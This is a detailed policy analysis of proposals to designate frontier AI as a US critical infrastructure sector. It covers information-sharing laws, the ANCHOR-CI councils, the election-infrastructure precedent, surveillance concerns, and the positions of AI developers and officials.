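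On November 1, 35 business groups asked Congress to use the annual defense authorization bill to renew the law for ten years. The House version includes a ten-year renewal, but the Senate version doesn't (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). The groups argued that AI has made sharing more urgent by shortening the time between the discovery of a software flaw and its use in an attack.

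Senator Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked a long renewal. He wants it to bar the government from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech, a demand that reflects a complaint about CISA and the FBI rather than about threat data. Senior cybersecurity officials in the Trump administration want a straightforward extension. Paul could move to another committee in January, but that would be after the December deadline.

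If the law expires, companies can still share threat data, and what they shared while it was in force remains protected. But their lawyers would be more cautious about anything new. Daniel said he hadn't seen much change in sharing under the short extensions, though the uncertainty may have discouraged organizations from starting to share or sharing more. His concern seems to apply to frontier developers, whose arrangements are newer than the banks'.

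A President who designated AI couldn't block private lawsuits or create an antitrust exemption by memorandum, because only Congress can do either. A ten-year renewal of these legal protections would probably do more to make developers willing to share information than creating a new sector.

### Protected information under the 2002 act

A developer may also want to tell the government about its own weaknesses, such as the layout of the building where it keeps its model weights. Much of that isn't a threat indicator, but the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 offers separate protection for such information if a company gives it to DHS voluntarily and requests the protection.

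Material that CISA accepts is exempt from federal and state disclosure laws. Government agencies and private plaintiffs can't use material submitted in good faith directly in a civil case without the company's consent. A federal employee who knowingly leaks the material can go to prison for up to a year. Prosecutors can still use it in criminal cases, and a plaintiff can still get the same facts from another source. The 2002 act has no expiry date.

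This protection depends on what the information is about, not on the company's sector. According to CISA's *PCII Program Frequently Asked Questions*, the information must be nonpublic and relate to the security of "critical infrastructure or protected systems". Frontier AI may or may not meet the statutory definition of critical infrastructure, but "protected systems" is much broader and includes any computer system or service that directly or indirectly affects the viability of a critical infrastructure facility.

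A developer whose model helps run a hospital or a power grid already has a good argument that its security bears on critical infrastructure. A laboratory with an unreleased model and no customers has a weaker one, because no facility depends on the model yet, even though its weights may be the ones spies most want. Designation would help that laboratory, because CISA's reviewers would find it difficult to deny the connection after the President had put its industry on the list of critical infrastructure sectors.

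### Councils, sharing centers and the end of CIPAC

Companies and agencies share information through two main kinds of industry body. A sector coordinating council brings together leading companies and trade associations to discuss plans and policy with the government. An Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC) passes technical warnings among its members, often daily. Companies can set up an ISAC without federal permission, even if their industry isn't a designated sector.

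The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) creates a problem for councils that sharing centers mostly avoid. It normally requires public notice, open meetings and balanced membership when a group of outsiders gives an agency collective advice, and few companies would describe their security flaws under those conditions. From 2006, DHS solved this with the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), whose meetings were exempt from FACA under section 871 of the Homeland Security Act, according to CISA's *CIPAC Charter* (2023).

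DHS ended CIPAC in March 2025, citing an executive order on shrinking the federal bureaucracy. The sector councils lost their legal means of advising the government in private. Several industry representatives said their sectors had stopped discussing some sensitive matters with the government, according to Smart Cities Dive. Other channels stayed open, including CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative and the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, but they did not replace the councils' regular discussions. For more than a year, sectors had no protected forum of the kind that supporters of an AI sector want, despite being designated as critical infrastructure.

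### Who can join ANCHOR-CI

DHS announced CIPAC's replacement, ANCHOR-CI, in a Federal Register notice on July 1, 2026. It has councils for individual sectors, problems that cross sectors, industries that span several sectors, and regions. Members can include infrastructure operators, trade associations, state and local governments, and organizations with direct responsibility for cybersecurity or infrastructure security.

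ANCHOR-CI gives frontier developers a way to take part in information sharing without designation. In HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI*, former CISA official Kelly Rae Murray lists cloud providers, data center operators and "advanced technology firms" among the industries that did not fit naturally into the old system. CISA could create an industry council for frontier developers. It could also put them on a cross-sector council about AI threats, an example another former official gives in CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*.

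CyberScoop reported that CISA's director has the power to add individual companies to existing sectors, but the power may be narrower than that. Accounts of the notice describe a power to approve, remove and appoint council members. The director could therefore give OpenAI a seat on the information technology sector's council, which would give it much the same access to meetings as being added to the sector. But whether a company belongs to a sector for legal purposes, such as mandatory incident reports, depends on what the company does, not on whether it has a council seat.

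The director's power over membership is also a weakness. Under CIPAC, industry mostly chose its own representatives. Kolasky, the former CISA official, said in CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* that membership shouldn't depend on being in favor with an agency or administration. Anthropic has particular reason to worry, because it fought publicly with the Pentagon in early 2026 over how the military could use its models. Designation would not fix the problem, because the director has the same power over the sector councils.

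### What stays confidential

ANCHOR-CI's meetings are closed to the public, though CISA must post their agendas, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence professionals. The notice exempts ANCHOR-CI from FACA. CIPAC's charter already had the same exemption, although CyberScoop presented it as a key difference between the two.

The exemption protects discussions at council meetings more than it protects council records. Journalists and others can still request the records under the Freedom of Information Act, and an agency must release them unless that act or another law exempts them. A developer that brought a diagram of its defenses to a meeting would be wise to submit it under the 2002 act as well.

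Infrastructure companies have complained that ANCHOR-CI lacks CIPAC's liability protections. Errol Weiss of the health sector's sharing center told Smart Cities Dive that industry leaders had relied on those protections to speak candidly. He is surely right that companies felt safer under CIPAC, but section 871 only allows an exemption from FACA and doesn't let DHS shield companies from lawsuits. Companies' strongest protections came from the 2015 and 2002 laws, which is another reason to care more about renewing the 2015 law than about how the councils are designed.

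Another complaint is that ANCHOR-CI lasts only two years unless DHS renews it. Section 871 sets the same limit for every committee created under it, including CIPAC, and DHS can renew them any number of times. An AI sector's council would have the same uncertain future as the others, and a Secretary can end the whole arrangement quickly, as happened in March 2025.

### The promised AI sharing center

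In July 2025, Trump's AI Action Plan promised an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). DHS was to lead it, working with the Commerce Department's AI testing center and the National Cyber Director. There is no clear public sign that the AI-ISAC has opened. In August 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation still listed information sharing as something the AI sector lacked.

The plan called for the center to share information about AI security threats "across U.S. critical infrastructure sectors". That suggests a service for banks, hospitals and utilities that use AI, with developers as one source of warnings. It might not have given developers a private place to compare attempts to steal their model weights. Industry runs most sharing centers, but the federal government would have led this one. The administration promised the center without proposing to designate AI as critical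 infrastructure, and could open it without designation too.

In March 2025, without waiting for designation, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying model capabilities. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 probably protects much of the information about vulnerabilities and threats, but it fits information about capabilities less well. If a developer discovers that its model has become much better at designing pathogens, that is important news for its competitors but not a sign of a cyberattack. Designation wouldn't extend the law to such discoveries.

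Frontier AI developers also have channels to the government. In January 2025, CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative published a playbook, written with AI companies, for voluntarily sharing information about AI security incidents. In the other direction, agencies led by CISA and the NSA issued voluntary guidance in October 2026 asking frontier developers to strengthen the isolated environments where they test models (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*).

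The White House task force has been considering how to learn about attacks that use AI. On November 12, it discussed ways to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report them, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). These reports could help developers identify customers who misuse their models, but only if someone passes them on. CISA would be the obvious agency to do this, since it already works with operators in all 16 sectors.

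Developers already have arrangements for sharing information, but outsiders can't tell how much useful intelligence passes through them, and a small laboratory outside the Forum may receive none. Legal permission to share also doesn't guarantee that anyone will. DHS's inspector general found that the number of threat indicators shared through CISA's automated system fell by 93 percent between 2020 and 2022, although the 2015 law was in force throughout.

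### From an agency to a developer and its competitors

Suppose the NSA learns that a foreign intelligence service is using a flaw in cluster-management software to copy model weights. The NSA knows the address of one server the service uses and the name of one target, a frontier developer. The table assumes the 2015 law is still in force.

| Step | What makes it possible now | What designation would add |
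|---|---|---|
| The NSA decides what it can reveal | Federal procedures for sharing classified threats and declassifying them | Perhaps a lead agency that asks for this kind of intelligence |
| The developer gets the warning | Direct contact with the NSA, or a warning through CISA | A lead agency with a standing duty to pass it on, and clearer eligibility for clearances |
| The developer finds the server's address in its logs and tells CISA | The 2015 law's protections | Nothing |
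| CISA warns other developers without naming the victim | CISA's general power to share threat information | A better list of whom to warn |
| The developer warns its competitors directly | The 2015 law's antitrust protection and the Forum's agreement | Little, though a sector council would introduce security staff to each other |

This is most likely to fail near the beginning. If the NSA learned about the operation from a single spy, a warning could expose him. The agency might then say nothing, or give a classified briefing that the developer's one cleared employee couldn't repeat to the engineers who need to fix the flaw. Designation wouldn't change the NSA's duty to protect its sources, but a lead agency that understood AI clusters might persuade it to disclose the software flaw without revealing how it learned of the operation. Defenders often need to know only the flaw.

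Classification also limits the last step, because the 2015 law lets the developer share what it found in its own logs but not classified details from the briefing. Its competitors might learn which address to block without learning that a foreign government wants their weights. Knowing about the government could matter more, because a company that thinks it is facing ordinary criminals may think standard defenses are enough.

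According to CISA's *Information Sharing and Awareness*, the agency's automated sharing system doesn't tell other participants who supplied a threat indicator unless the supplier agrees. This can spare companies some embarrassment, but there are so few frontier developers that rivals may be able to guess the source.

A sector would help small companies most at the fourth step. CISA and the NSA know how to reach OpenAI, but they may not know about a small laboratory with no products. A lead agency responsible for listing the sector's companies would have a reason to find it. CISA could make the same list without designation, but no agency clearly has that job now.

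### Whether designation would expand surveillance

Boguslaw (2026) raises the most serious civil liberties objection in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, an article in the progressive magazine The American Prospect. He writes that designation would let AI companies and federal law enforcement exchange more information on US citizens. Citing unnamed sources, he adds that designation would serve largely to increase surveillance of individual critics of AI.

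Designation wouldn't give the FBI new surveillance powers or give developers a new legal right to hand over their users' conversations. The 2015 law already applies to developers, so its privacy risks exist whether or not AI is designated. Congress also excluded conduct protected by the First Amendment from the law's definition of a threat, so an angry post about OpenAI or a lawful march outside a data center is not a threat indicator.

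Those limits have gaps. The government can use shared indicators for some purposes beyond cybersecurity, including preventing a specific threat of "serious economic harm", a vague phrase. The company decides what personal information is directly related to a threat. Developers also know far more about people than a dam operator does, because users tell chatbots about their health, work and politics. These are good reasons for Congress to tighten the 2015 law when renewing it, but they apply equally whether or not AI is designated.

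The objection is stronger when applied to the 2002 act. The information it protects can include threatened interference with critical infrastructure by physical attack "or other similar conduct" that breaks the law or harms interstate commerce. A data center's owner could submit a file on activists who planned to block the center's gate. If CISA accepted the file, the activists couldn't get it through a freedom of information request. The owner may be able to do this already, since many data centers serve hospitals and banks, but designation would strengthen the owner's claim to protection.

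Closed council meetings raise a similar concern. DHS says law enforcement and intelligence officials may take part in ANCHOR-CI, and such councils normally discuss physical security. A developer's security chief could use a meeting to complain about protesters. The chief could already call the FBI, but regular private contact makes it easier for such complaints to become routine.

Federal law offers some protection. The Privacy Act generally bars agencies from keeping records on how people exercise their First Amendment rights, with an exception for authorized law enforcement work. The exception is broad, and agencies have gone too far before. In 2020, without needing the news media to be designated critical infrastructure, DHS's intelligence office circulated reports on journalists who had published leaked documents about its response to protests in Portland, Oregon.

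State laws could harm protesters more directly. Since 2017, more than a dozen states have raised penalties for trespassing at critical infrastructure or damaging it, mostly in response to pipeline protests. These laws usually list the facilities they cover, so a federal designation wouldn't automatically add data centers, but it would give legislators a convenient argument for adding them.

Boguslaw's account of the lobbying is less convincing. He describes a months-long push by AI industry groups, but the first organization he discusses, Americans for Responsible Innovation, is a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation. Its report asks Congress to let the executive branch set security baselines for AI infrastructure, which would be an odd request from a group working for the industry. The nonprofit has an indirect connection to the AI developer Anthropic, which gave $20 million in 2026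 to Public First Action, a political group that the nonprofit's president, Brad Carson, helped found. This connection doesn't show that Anthropic was behind the proposal.

Industry has also taken part in the debate. Anthropic suggested something similar to designation in 2023, and a telecommunications trade group saw benefits in a separate council for data center companies. But most of the public campaign has come from policy groups.

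Supporters can reply that they want developers and agencies to exchange information about attackers. Defending against the threats Americans for Responsible Innovation describes, such as poisoned training data and compromised suppliers, doesn't require information about critics. This is a good answer to the claim that designation is meant for surveillance, but surveillance could still be a side effect.

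Supporters could reduce that risk with little loss of security. The President could use the memorandum creating the sector to bar councils from collecting or sharing information about lawful protest and speech. CISA could refuse to protect files about individuals under the 2002 act unless the files described a specific threat of violence, sabotage or intrusion. Neither rule would deprive a developer of information useful for keeping spies away from its weights.

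## What earlier decisions on elections, space and cloud computing show

The closest precedent for an AI subsector is election infrastructure, which DHS designated in January 2017. The designation created councils and regular contact between officials, but most of the practical help depended on funding and the priorities of CISA's leaders. When both changed in 2025, much of the help ended even though the designation remained.

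### How elections became a subsector

In August 2016 the FBI announced that hackers had attacked some states' election systems to steal data. DHS offered the states help that month, and most accepted, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Designation of Election Systems as Critical Infrastructure* (2019). On January 6, 2017, two weeks before President Obama left office, Homeland Security Secretary Jeh Johnson made election infrastructure a subsector of government facilities.

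Johnson did this without a new law or presidential directive. In *Designation of Election Infrastructure as a Subsector*, a draft memo the government released in 2019, he informed the under secretary responsible, Suzanne Spaulding, of his decision. His public announcement, *Statement by Secretary Jeh Johnson on the Designation of Election Infrastructure* (2017), covered polling places, storage facilities, voter registration databases and voting machines. Johnson said DHS would help only officials who asked, and he ruled out any federal takeover or regulation of elections.

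Many state officials objected anyway. In February 2017 the National Association of Secretaries of State, which represents most states' chief election officials, adopted its *NASS Resolution Opposing the Designation of Elections as Critical Infrastructure*. The association cited the states' constitutional authority over elections and complained that Johnson had not held the thorough discussion he had promised first. Indiana's secretary of state, Connie Lawson (2017), in *Russian Interference in the 2016 Election*, told a Senate committee that Johnson hadn't mentioned the designation when she and her colleagues spoke with him the day before the announcement. She worried that voluntary standards would become compulsory and that secrecy rules for critical infrastructure would hide work that voters can normally watch, such as the testing of voting equipment.

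Compulsory standards didn't follow the election designation. Trump's first Secretary of Homeland Security, John Kelly, kept the designation. In 2019 the Congressional Research Service found that DHS still had no power to regulate election infrastructure. In the first Congress after the designation, a few bills would have set mandatory standards or let an agency write them, but none received a committee or floor vote.

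### What election offices received

The new subsector took about a year to organize. Its government council began in October 2017, and a council for voting-machine makers and other suppliers followed in February 2018. The Elections Infrastructure Information Sharing and Analysis Center (EI-ISAC), a free service that DHS funded, opened the same month.

Security clearances were slow too. DHS had cited threat sharing to justify the designation, but nearly six months later no secretary of state was authorized to receive classified threat information, according to Lawson. CISA's *Election Infrastructure Subsector-Specific Plan* (2024) describes a clearance program for election officials and their suppliers but says the vast majority of local officials still had no clearance.

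The sharing center grew from 1,384 local election offices at the end of 2018 to 2,267 in November 2019, according to GAO's *Election Security* (2020). By 2024 it had more than 3,500 members of all kinds. The country has about 10,300 local election jurisdictions, so at most about a third of them had joined after six years of free membership.

GAO also published CISA's count of the main services it provided from the start of 2018 to early November 2019.

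| Service | Provided to states | Provided to local jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scanning | 40 | 161 |
| Risk and vulnerability assessments | 26 | 20 |
| Remote penetration tests | 4 | 44 |
| Tests with fake phishing emails | 10 | 5 |
| Posters on local election security | 19 | 1,202 |

These figures count services rather than recipients, and some offices may have received the same service twice. Even so, CISA scanned the systems of fewer than 2 percent of local jurisdictions. Its most widely delivered service was a poster describing an office's security measures, which might reassure voters but wouldn't protect the office's systems.

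Officials in seven of the eight states GAO interviewed were very satisfied with CISA's help, and officials in five said their relationship with the agency had improved markedly since early 2017. GAO warned against generalizing from this small sample. Reviews of CISA's work in 2018 found that classified briefings didn't always include recommendations officials could act on, or an unclassified version they could share with their technical staff.

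### Separating designation from money and alarm

Some of this help didn't depend on designation. Lawson testified that 33 states and 36 counties had used DHS's voluntary services by Election Day in 2016, two months before Johnson made the designation. Three years later, CISA had provided scanning to at most 40 states. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first covers every kind of help and the second only scanning, but they suggest that designation made little difference to how many states took part, though participation by local offices had more room to grow.

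CISA officials told GAO in 2019 that they gave election requests priority over those from the other sectors because of guidance from the agency's director. Designation also can't explain this priority, because the other sectors were designated too.

Congress separately provided $380 million in fiscal year 2018 in response to concerns about election security. The money went to the states through the Election Assistance Commission under a 2002 law and didn't require a designation.

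Public alarm probably mattered too. In June 2017, election officials learned from a leaked NSA report that 122 local election offices had received phishing emails in a Russian military operation. After that, many offices would have had good reason to accept federal help whatever their legal status.

The councils are the clearest result of designating elections as critical infrastructure. The Congressional Research Service says the designation gave DHS the authority to set up formal ways of coordinating with the subsector. It also raised the priority of Treasury sanctions against foreign attackers and brought elections under a nonbinding 2015 United Nations report. In that report, experts from 20 countries, including Russia, agreed that countries should not conduct cyberattacks that intentionally damage critical infrastructure or impair its services to the public. Designating AI might therefore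 strengthen a diplomatic protest against sabotage of a model, but a spy who only copied the model's weights would not violate that norm.

### What happened when support ended

In March 2025, CISA (2025) told Representative Joseph Morelle, a New York Democrat, that it had paused all work focused on election security during a review. It had also ended funding for several of the EI-ISAC's activities, saying they no longer served the department's priorities. It said election offices would still have access to the same support as other sectors.

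The $10 million in annual funding that CISA cut had supported both the EI-ISAC and a larger center for state and local governments, according to The Record's *CISA cuts $10 million annually from ISAC funding for states*. A CISA spokesperson said the cut was less than half of what the agency gave the two centers, Route Fifty's *What’s next for cybersecurity, election info sharing?* (2025) reported.

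Elections remained a designated subsector, but election offices kept getting less help. In November 2025, CISA did not run the Election Day situation room it had run for years, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Elections Face Security Test as DHS Cuts Local Support* (2025). The EI-ISAC began charging for membership and now serves fewer offices.

In April 2026, Congress directed CISA to continue its election security program, including the sharing center. By September, the center had received none of the more than $39.6 million that Congress had appropriated, according to a letter from Morelle and the Office of Senator Padilla (2026). Alex Padilla had been wary of the designation when he was California's secretary of state, saying in the California Secretary of State's *Secretary Padilla Responds to DHS Designation of Election Systems as Critical Infrastructure* (2017) that it raised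 "important questions". In 2026, he was asking DHS to restore the services that had followed the designation.

CISA published a new election security plan 40 days before the 2026 midterms, more than a month later than promised. By then, some officials had paid for private services (Swenson, *US cybersecurity agency releases election infrastructure plan 40 days before midterms*, 2026). The day before the vote, the New York Times reported that CISA would be "largely absent" (quoted in Political Wire, *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms*, 2026).

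These cuts test the value of designation better than its first years did, because money and political support disappeared while the legal status stayed the same. The test is imperfect because CISA was also losing about a third of its staff, which affected every sector. Election offices had a lead agency, councils and an information-sharing center, which is most of what supporters want for AI, but they still lost most of the help designed for them.

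### Space systems and the bioeconomy

Space systems have a good case for designation but still don't have a sector. In 2023, CSC 2.0 recommended creating one in *Time to Designate Space Systems as Critical Infrastructure*, a report by Cilluffo, Montgomery and colleagues. CSC 2.0 is the nonprofit successor to the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a bipartisan body that Congress created to propose a national cyber strategy. Cilluffo and colleagues pointed out that much existing infrastructure relies on satellites for positioning, images and communications, and that adversaries had tested ways to destroy them. A long failure of satellite positioning would be a clearer example of a debilitating disruption than any AI outage so far.

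Biden nevertheless left space out of NSM-22 a year later. Bills to create a space sector failed in two successive Congresses. One obstacle was the dispute over which agency would lead the sector, which Matt Hayden, a former DHS official, told CyberScoop was like "trying to find an owner". Overlap with existing sectors probably made this harder, because a department that already works with satellite companies has little reason to give up responsibility for them.

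The report's backers wrote in SpaceNews' *Time to designate space systems as critical infrastructure* that designation wouldn't be enough and that Congress would also have to give the lead agency the resources to do its job. What happened to elections after 2025 suggests they were right.

Space companies founded their own information-sharing center in 2019 without waiting for the government to designate space as a sector. Food and agriculture has been a designated sector for more than two decades, but according to the Congressional Research Service, its center closed in 2008 because too few companies used it. Food companies then shared information through a group inside the technology industry's center, and in 2023 they relaunched that group as a center of their own. In both industries, companies' own interest seems to have mattered more than federal status.

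The proposal for a bioeconomy sector did not advance beyond DHS's 2021 review of the critical infrastructure sectors. Biotechnology companies make drugs, crops and industrial chemicals, so many already belong to the healthcare, food or chemical sectors. A new sector would have overlapped with the work of several lead agencies, as a broad AI sector would.

### Cloud providers and the bargain Congress didn't pass

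With cloud computing, lawmakers have mostly tried to single out the largest companies rather than create a sector. In 2019, after a hacker stole Capital One customers' data from Amazon's cloud, House Democrats Katie Porter and Nydia Velázquez asked financial regulators to consider designating the leading cloud providers as systemically important to banking. That could have brought the providers under federal supervision, but the regulators didn't designate them.

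The Solarium Commission proposed a broader approach, in which the government would identify "systemically important critical infrastructure" and its owners would meet security baselines and report attacks. In return, the owners might get protection from lawsuits or priority for federal help after an attack, according to PubKGroup's *Carrots and Sticks Proposed for “Systemically Important Critical Infrastructure”*. Obama's 2013 order on listing critical infrastructure had excluded commercial information technology. But PubKGroup's *Critical Infrastructure Designation for Major Cloud Service Providers* reports that lawmakers considered including Amazon, Microsoft and Google's clouds because so many services run on them.

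Lawmakers disagreed about whether companies should have to report incidents in return. John Katko of New York, the senior Republican on the House Homeland Security Committee, wanted reporting to be voluntary, while two Democrats on the committee, Jim Langevin of Rhode Island and Yvette Clarke of New York, wanted it to be mandatory. Katko's approach would have been easier for industry to accept, but it risked rewarding companies for their importance even if their security was poor.

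In March 2022, Congress passed CIRCIA, which requires reporting from far more companies than the bargain would have covered. Later that year, the House put Langevin's plan for systemically important companies into its annual defense bill. Banking groups opposed the plan, arguing that banks already had regulators and would face duplicate requirements. The final law did not include the plan.

Biden's 2024 list of systemically important entities later gave those on it priority for federal help, but not protection from lawsuits. The surviving parts of the bargain were therefore adopted separately, and nobody knows whether the full bargain would have made companies more secure.

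The bargain would be harder to write for frontier AI. If a thief used a stolen model to shut down a hospital, the hospital might sue the developer for careless security. Protecting the developer from that lawsuit would leave the hospital with the loss, which seems fair only if the developer had met a demanding standard. But no developer can yet be confident of stopping the best intelligence services. If Congress wanted a standard that companies could meet, it would have to accept one that those services could get past.

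### What carries over to frontier AI

Frontier AI would be much easier to organize than elections. Americans for Responsible Innovation says only a handful of companies build the models that other industries depend on, so a single council could include all of them. But the free scans that helped counties would help these companies little, and the classified warnings that would help them most were among the slowest benefits to reach election officials.

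Because AI developers are private companies, the states' constitutional objection wouldn't apply to them. For the same reason, the lack of federal regulation after the election designation is only weak evidence about whether designating AI would lead to regulation. States resisted federal control of elections long before 2017, and Congress had already limited federal rulemaking on elections. Congress has broad power to regulate companies that do business across state lines, including AI developers.

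Private ownership also affects how much companies spend on security. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2011 study which found that infrastructure owners based security spending mainly on their own costs and benefits, and that many expected the government to cover the wider costs of a terrorist attack. A frontier developer has a strong commercial reason to prevent theft of its model weights. It has less reason to pay for protection against the harm a thief could do to others, and designation wouldn't change that.

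A voluntary partnership with AI developers could be weaker because they have no specialized federal regulator. In the oil and gas industry, companies have been most active in such partnerships in heavily regulated areas such as offshore drilling, according to the Congressional Research Service. The less regulated onshore business doesn't appear to have produced anything comparable. A plausible explanation is that companies cooperate more readily when a regulator could otherwise impose its own rules.

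A 2013 study in the same report is more encouraging for AI. It found that fewer than half of the 16 sectors had strong groups of companies working on infrastructure protection. The strongest groups were in industries that had effective trade associations and faced specific threats to individual companies. Frontier developers have an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, and face a specific threat, the theft of their model weights. A council of developers would therefore probably work hard on preventing theft.

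## Who supports designation, who resists it and what they would do instead

Policy groups have pushed harder for designation than frontier developers have. Anthropic once suggested something close to it, but the latest plans from Anthropic and OpenAI focus on binding rules for developers, which designation can't create. CISA's acting director sees AI as a product of critical infrastructure rather than part of it. Two former officials expect the government to designate AI eventually.

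### What developers have asked for

In *Frontier Model Security* (2023), Anthropic valued designation mainly as "a vehicle for enhanced cooperation and information sharing" between companies and agencies. It thought security measures could begin as voluntary arrangements and that the government might later make them compulsory. It wanted to start with federal contracts, which could require "two-party control", meaning that no employee can enter a sensitive system without a colleague's approval. Many developers rent computing power from cloud companies that also sell to the government, so Anthropic expected such contract terms to affect the whole market much as regulation would.

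Anthropic's later security proposals left out the subsector. In its March 2025 suggestions for the AI Action Plan, Anthropic (2025) urged the White House to treat powerful AI as a "critical national asset", a phrase with no legal effect. The measures it requested don't require designation. To protect developers, it asked for classified and unclassified channels to the intelligence agencies, modeled on the sharing centers that infrastructure sectors use. It also wanted faster security clearances and new federal standards for securing AI clusters.

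Anthropic's (2026) framework for federal legislation, published in June, doesn't ask for designation either. It would cover companies that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations, if they also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would have to protect their model weights and training systems against outsiders and their own staff. They would also have to test their defenses regularly and tell a government agency what kinds of weaknesses they found and whether they fixed them.

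This plan would close some gaps that designation leaves open. It would make security tests compulsory and require developers to report the theft of model weights within 15 days, even if nobody had been hurt. It would also give developers a channel for reporting distillation, which CIRCIA and the 2015 information-sharing law mostly don't cover. The plan would still leave out small laboratories with valuable unreleased models and little money, and it doesn't say which agency would be in charge.

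OpenAI has moved from asking for legal protection toward accepting legal duties. In March 2025 it proposed that companies could volunteer their models for federal review in exchange for liability protection, including relief from state rules on frontier model security, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said part of the incentive should be that companies "don't have to go through the state stuff".

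OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) asks Congress to require protection of model weights, annual outside audits and reports of serious incidents, including unauthorized access to weights. It opposes "blanket safe harbors" from liability. OpenAI would build the system around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing center. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would need its evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but couldn't block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline.

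The two companies disagree about state laws. OpenAI wants a comprehensive federal law to replace state rules on frontier safety. Anthropic would accept that only if the federal law were at least as strong as the toughest measures in its own framework, and only for the specific subjects the law covered. A President can't override state laws by adding AI to the list of sectors, so designation would not settle this dispute. That may be one reason neither company built its 2026 plan around a new sector.

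Google and Microsoft share threat information with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, and Google and Meta have agreed to the White House's outside audits. A company could do either of these things whether it supports or opposes designation, so they don't show where the three companies stand.

The Data Center Coalition, the main data center trade group, has concentrated on construction. It sent the White House more than 30 recommendations for the AI Action Plan, emphasizing access to power, supply chains and trained workers. Its *DCC Statement on White House Ratepayer Protection Pledge* calls data centers "this critical infrastructure", but it is about expanding them while keeping electricity affordable and doesn't request designation. USTelecom came closer to requesting it at the April 2026 House hearing, when its witness saw a benefit in a separate council for data center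 companies.

### What officials expect

The clearest official reason for not treating AI as a sector comes from Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, who says AI derives from other infrastructure. GovCIO Media presents this as CISA's own view and notes that "some industry sectors", which it doesn't name, want AI to have the designation.

AI depends on other infrastructure, as Andersen says, but so do industries already on the list. Banks can't process payments without electricity and communications, yet financial services is a critical infrastructure sector because the country would suffer badly if payments stopped. A better reason to leave AI out would be that the country can still manage without it, which Andersen could plausibly argue on present evidence. That reason would weaken as more essential services came to rely on frontier models.

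He has been more willing to build arrangements for AI that don't need a new sector. In February 2026, CyberScoop reported that he was discussing plans for an AI sharing center. He also favors flexibility in hiring. According to Geller, he told reporters in September that he needed people who could "pivot from day to day". That would be hard to reconcile with a large permanent staff for one new sector.

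Former officials Matt Hayden and Bob Kolasky expect designation. Hayden told CyberScoop that, at least, frontier models will one day count as critical infrastructure, either in a new sector or through existing ones such as information technology. Kolasky expects the government to designate companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, along with data center operators.

These are predictions, and neither man gave a date. Hayden's version could come true with little change, because developers can already claim to belong to the information technology sector. Kolasky also stressed finding out how existing sectors depend on AI and making them more resilient, which would be useful even if his prediction is wrong.

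### Who would lead an AI sector

Hayden predicted a turf war over which agency would lead on AI security. At least four have a plausible claim, and each is strong in a different part of the work.

Americans for Responsible Innovation favors CISA as the lead agency. The group's Jessica Maksimov cited CISA's legal mission and its experience leading eight sectors. The choice would also be practical, because developers' incident reports under CIRCIA will go to CISA anyway, and the 2015 law protects companies most reliably when they share threat data through its parent department. But CISA is short of staff, and Andrew Garbarino, chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, has questioned how it led the telecommunications sector after the Chinese hacking group Salt Typhoon broke into phone companies. The White House has also not always put CISA first on AI. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber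 agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported that the agency at first had no access to Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding software flaws.

The Commerce Department's CAISI already tests developers' models under voluntary agreements. Its staff probably understand the models better than CISA's do. But evaluating a model is very different from finding an intruder in the network that stores its weights, and CAISI would need help from other agencies with the latter.

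The National Security Agency (NSA) knows the most about foreign intelligence services, the thieves developers should worry about most. Trump gave it the job of assessing frontier models' hacking abilities. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) points out that OpenAI wants civilian agencies to oversee frontier safety instead. Developers with customers abroad have a commercial reason to prefer civilian oversight. The NSA also spies on other countries' networks, so it may sometimes want to keep secret a software flaw that a developer would want to fix.

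The Treasury Department seems the least natural choice for lead agency, but it already has that role for the financial sector, and Trump put it in charge of a new clearinghouse for software flaws. It would bring more influence within the administration than technical knowledge of AI clusters.

Two agencies could share the job, as Agriculture and Health and Human Services do for food. CISA could handle security while Commerce handled questions about the models. But a theft of model weights would involve both, so they would have to agree in advance on who took charge.

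Andersen would rather not depend on these titles. In March 2026 he said the agency with the best relationship with a company should lead, according to CyberScoop's *CISA official advises agencies not to get too hung up*. He wanted to avoid a repeat of Guam, where federal agencies rushed in "like kids chasing a soccer ball" after Microsoft blamed the Chinese group Volt Typhoon for attacks on infrastructure there in 2023.

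His approach could work well for OpenAI or Anthropic, which already know people at several agencies, but it would work badly for a new laboratory that has no contacts and needs to know whom to call. The Guam case could even support having a clear lead agency, although every infrastructure sector already had one in 2023 and the agencies still interfered with each other.

### Help without regulation

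Supporters can present designation as a way to get federal help without new rules, which is mostly accurate under the law. The Congressional Research Service describes the federal system for the 16 sectors as a set of voluntary partnerships between agencies and companies.

But much of that help is available now, so the argument is better evidence that designation would burden developers little than that it would benefit them. Some of the most useful items on the supporters' list also don't require a new sector. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the President to have the intelligence agencies produce formal estimates of the risks to AI companies and, where the law allows, share them with the industry. Developers could learn a great deal from these estimates about who is trying to steal their weights, and the President could order them now without changing the list of sectors.

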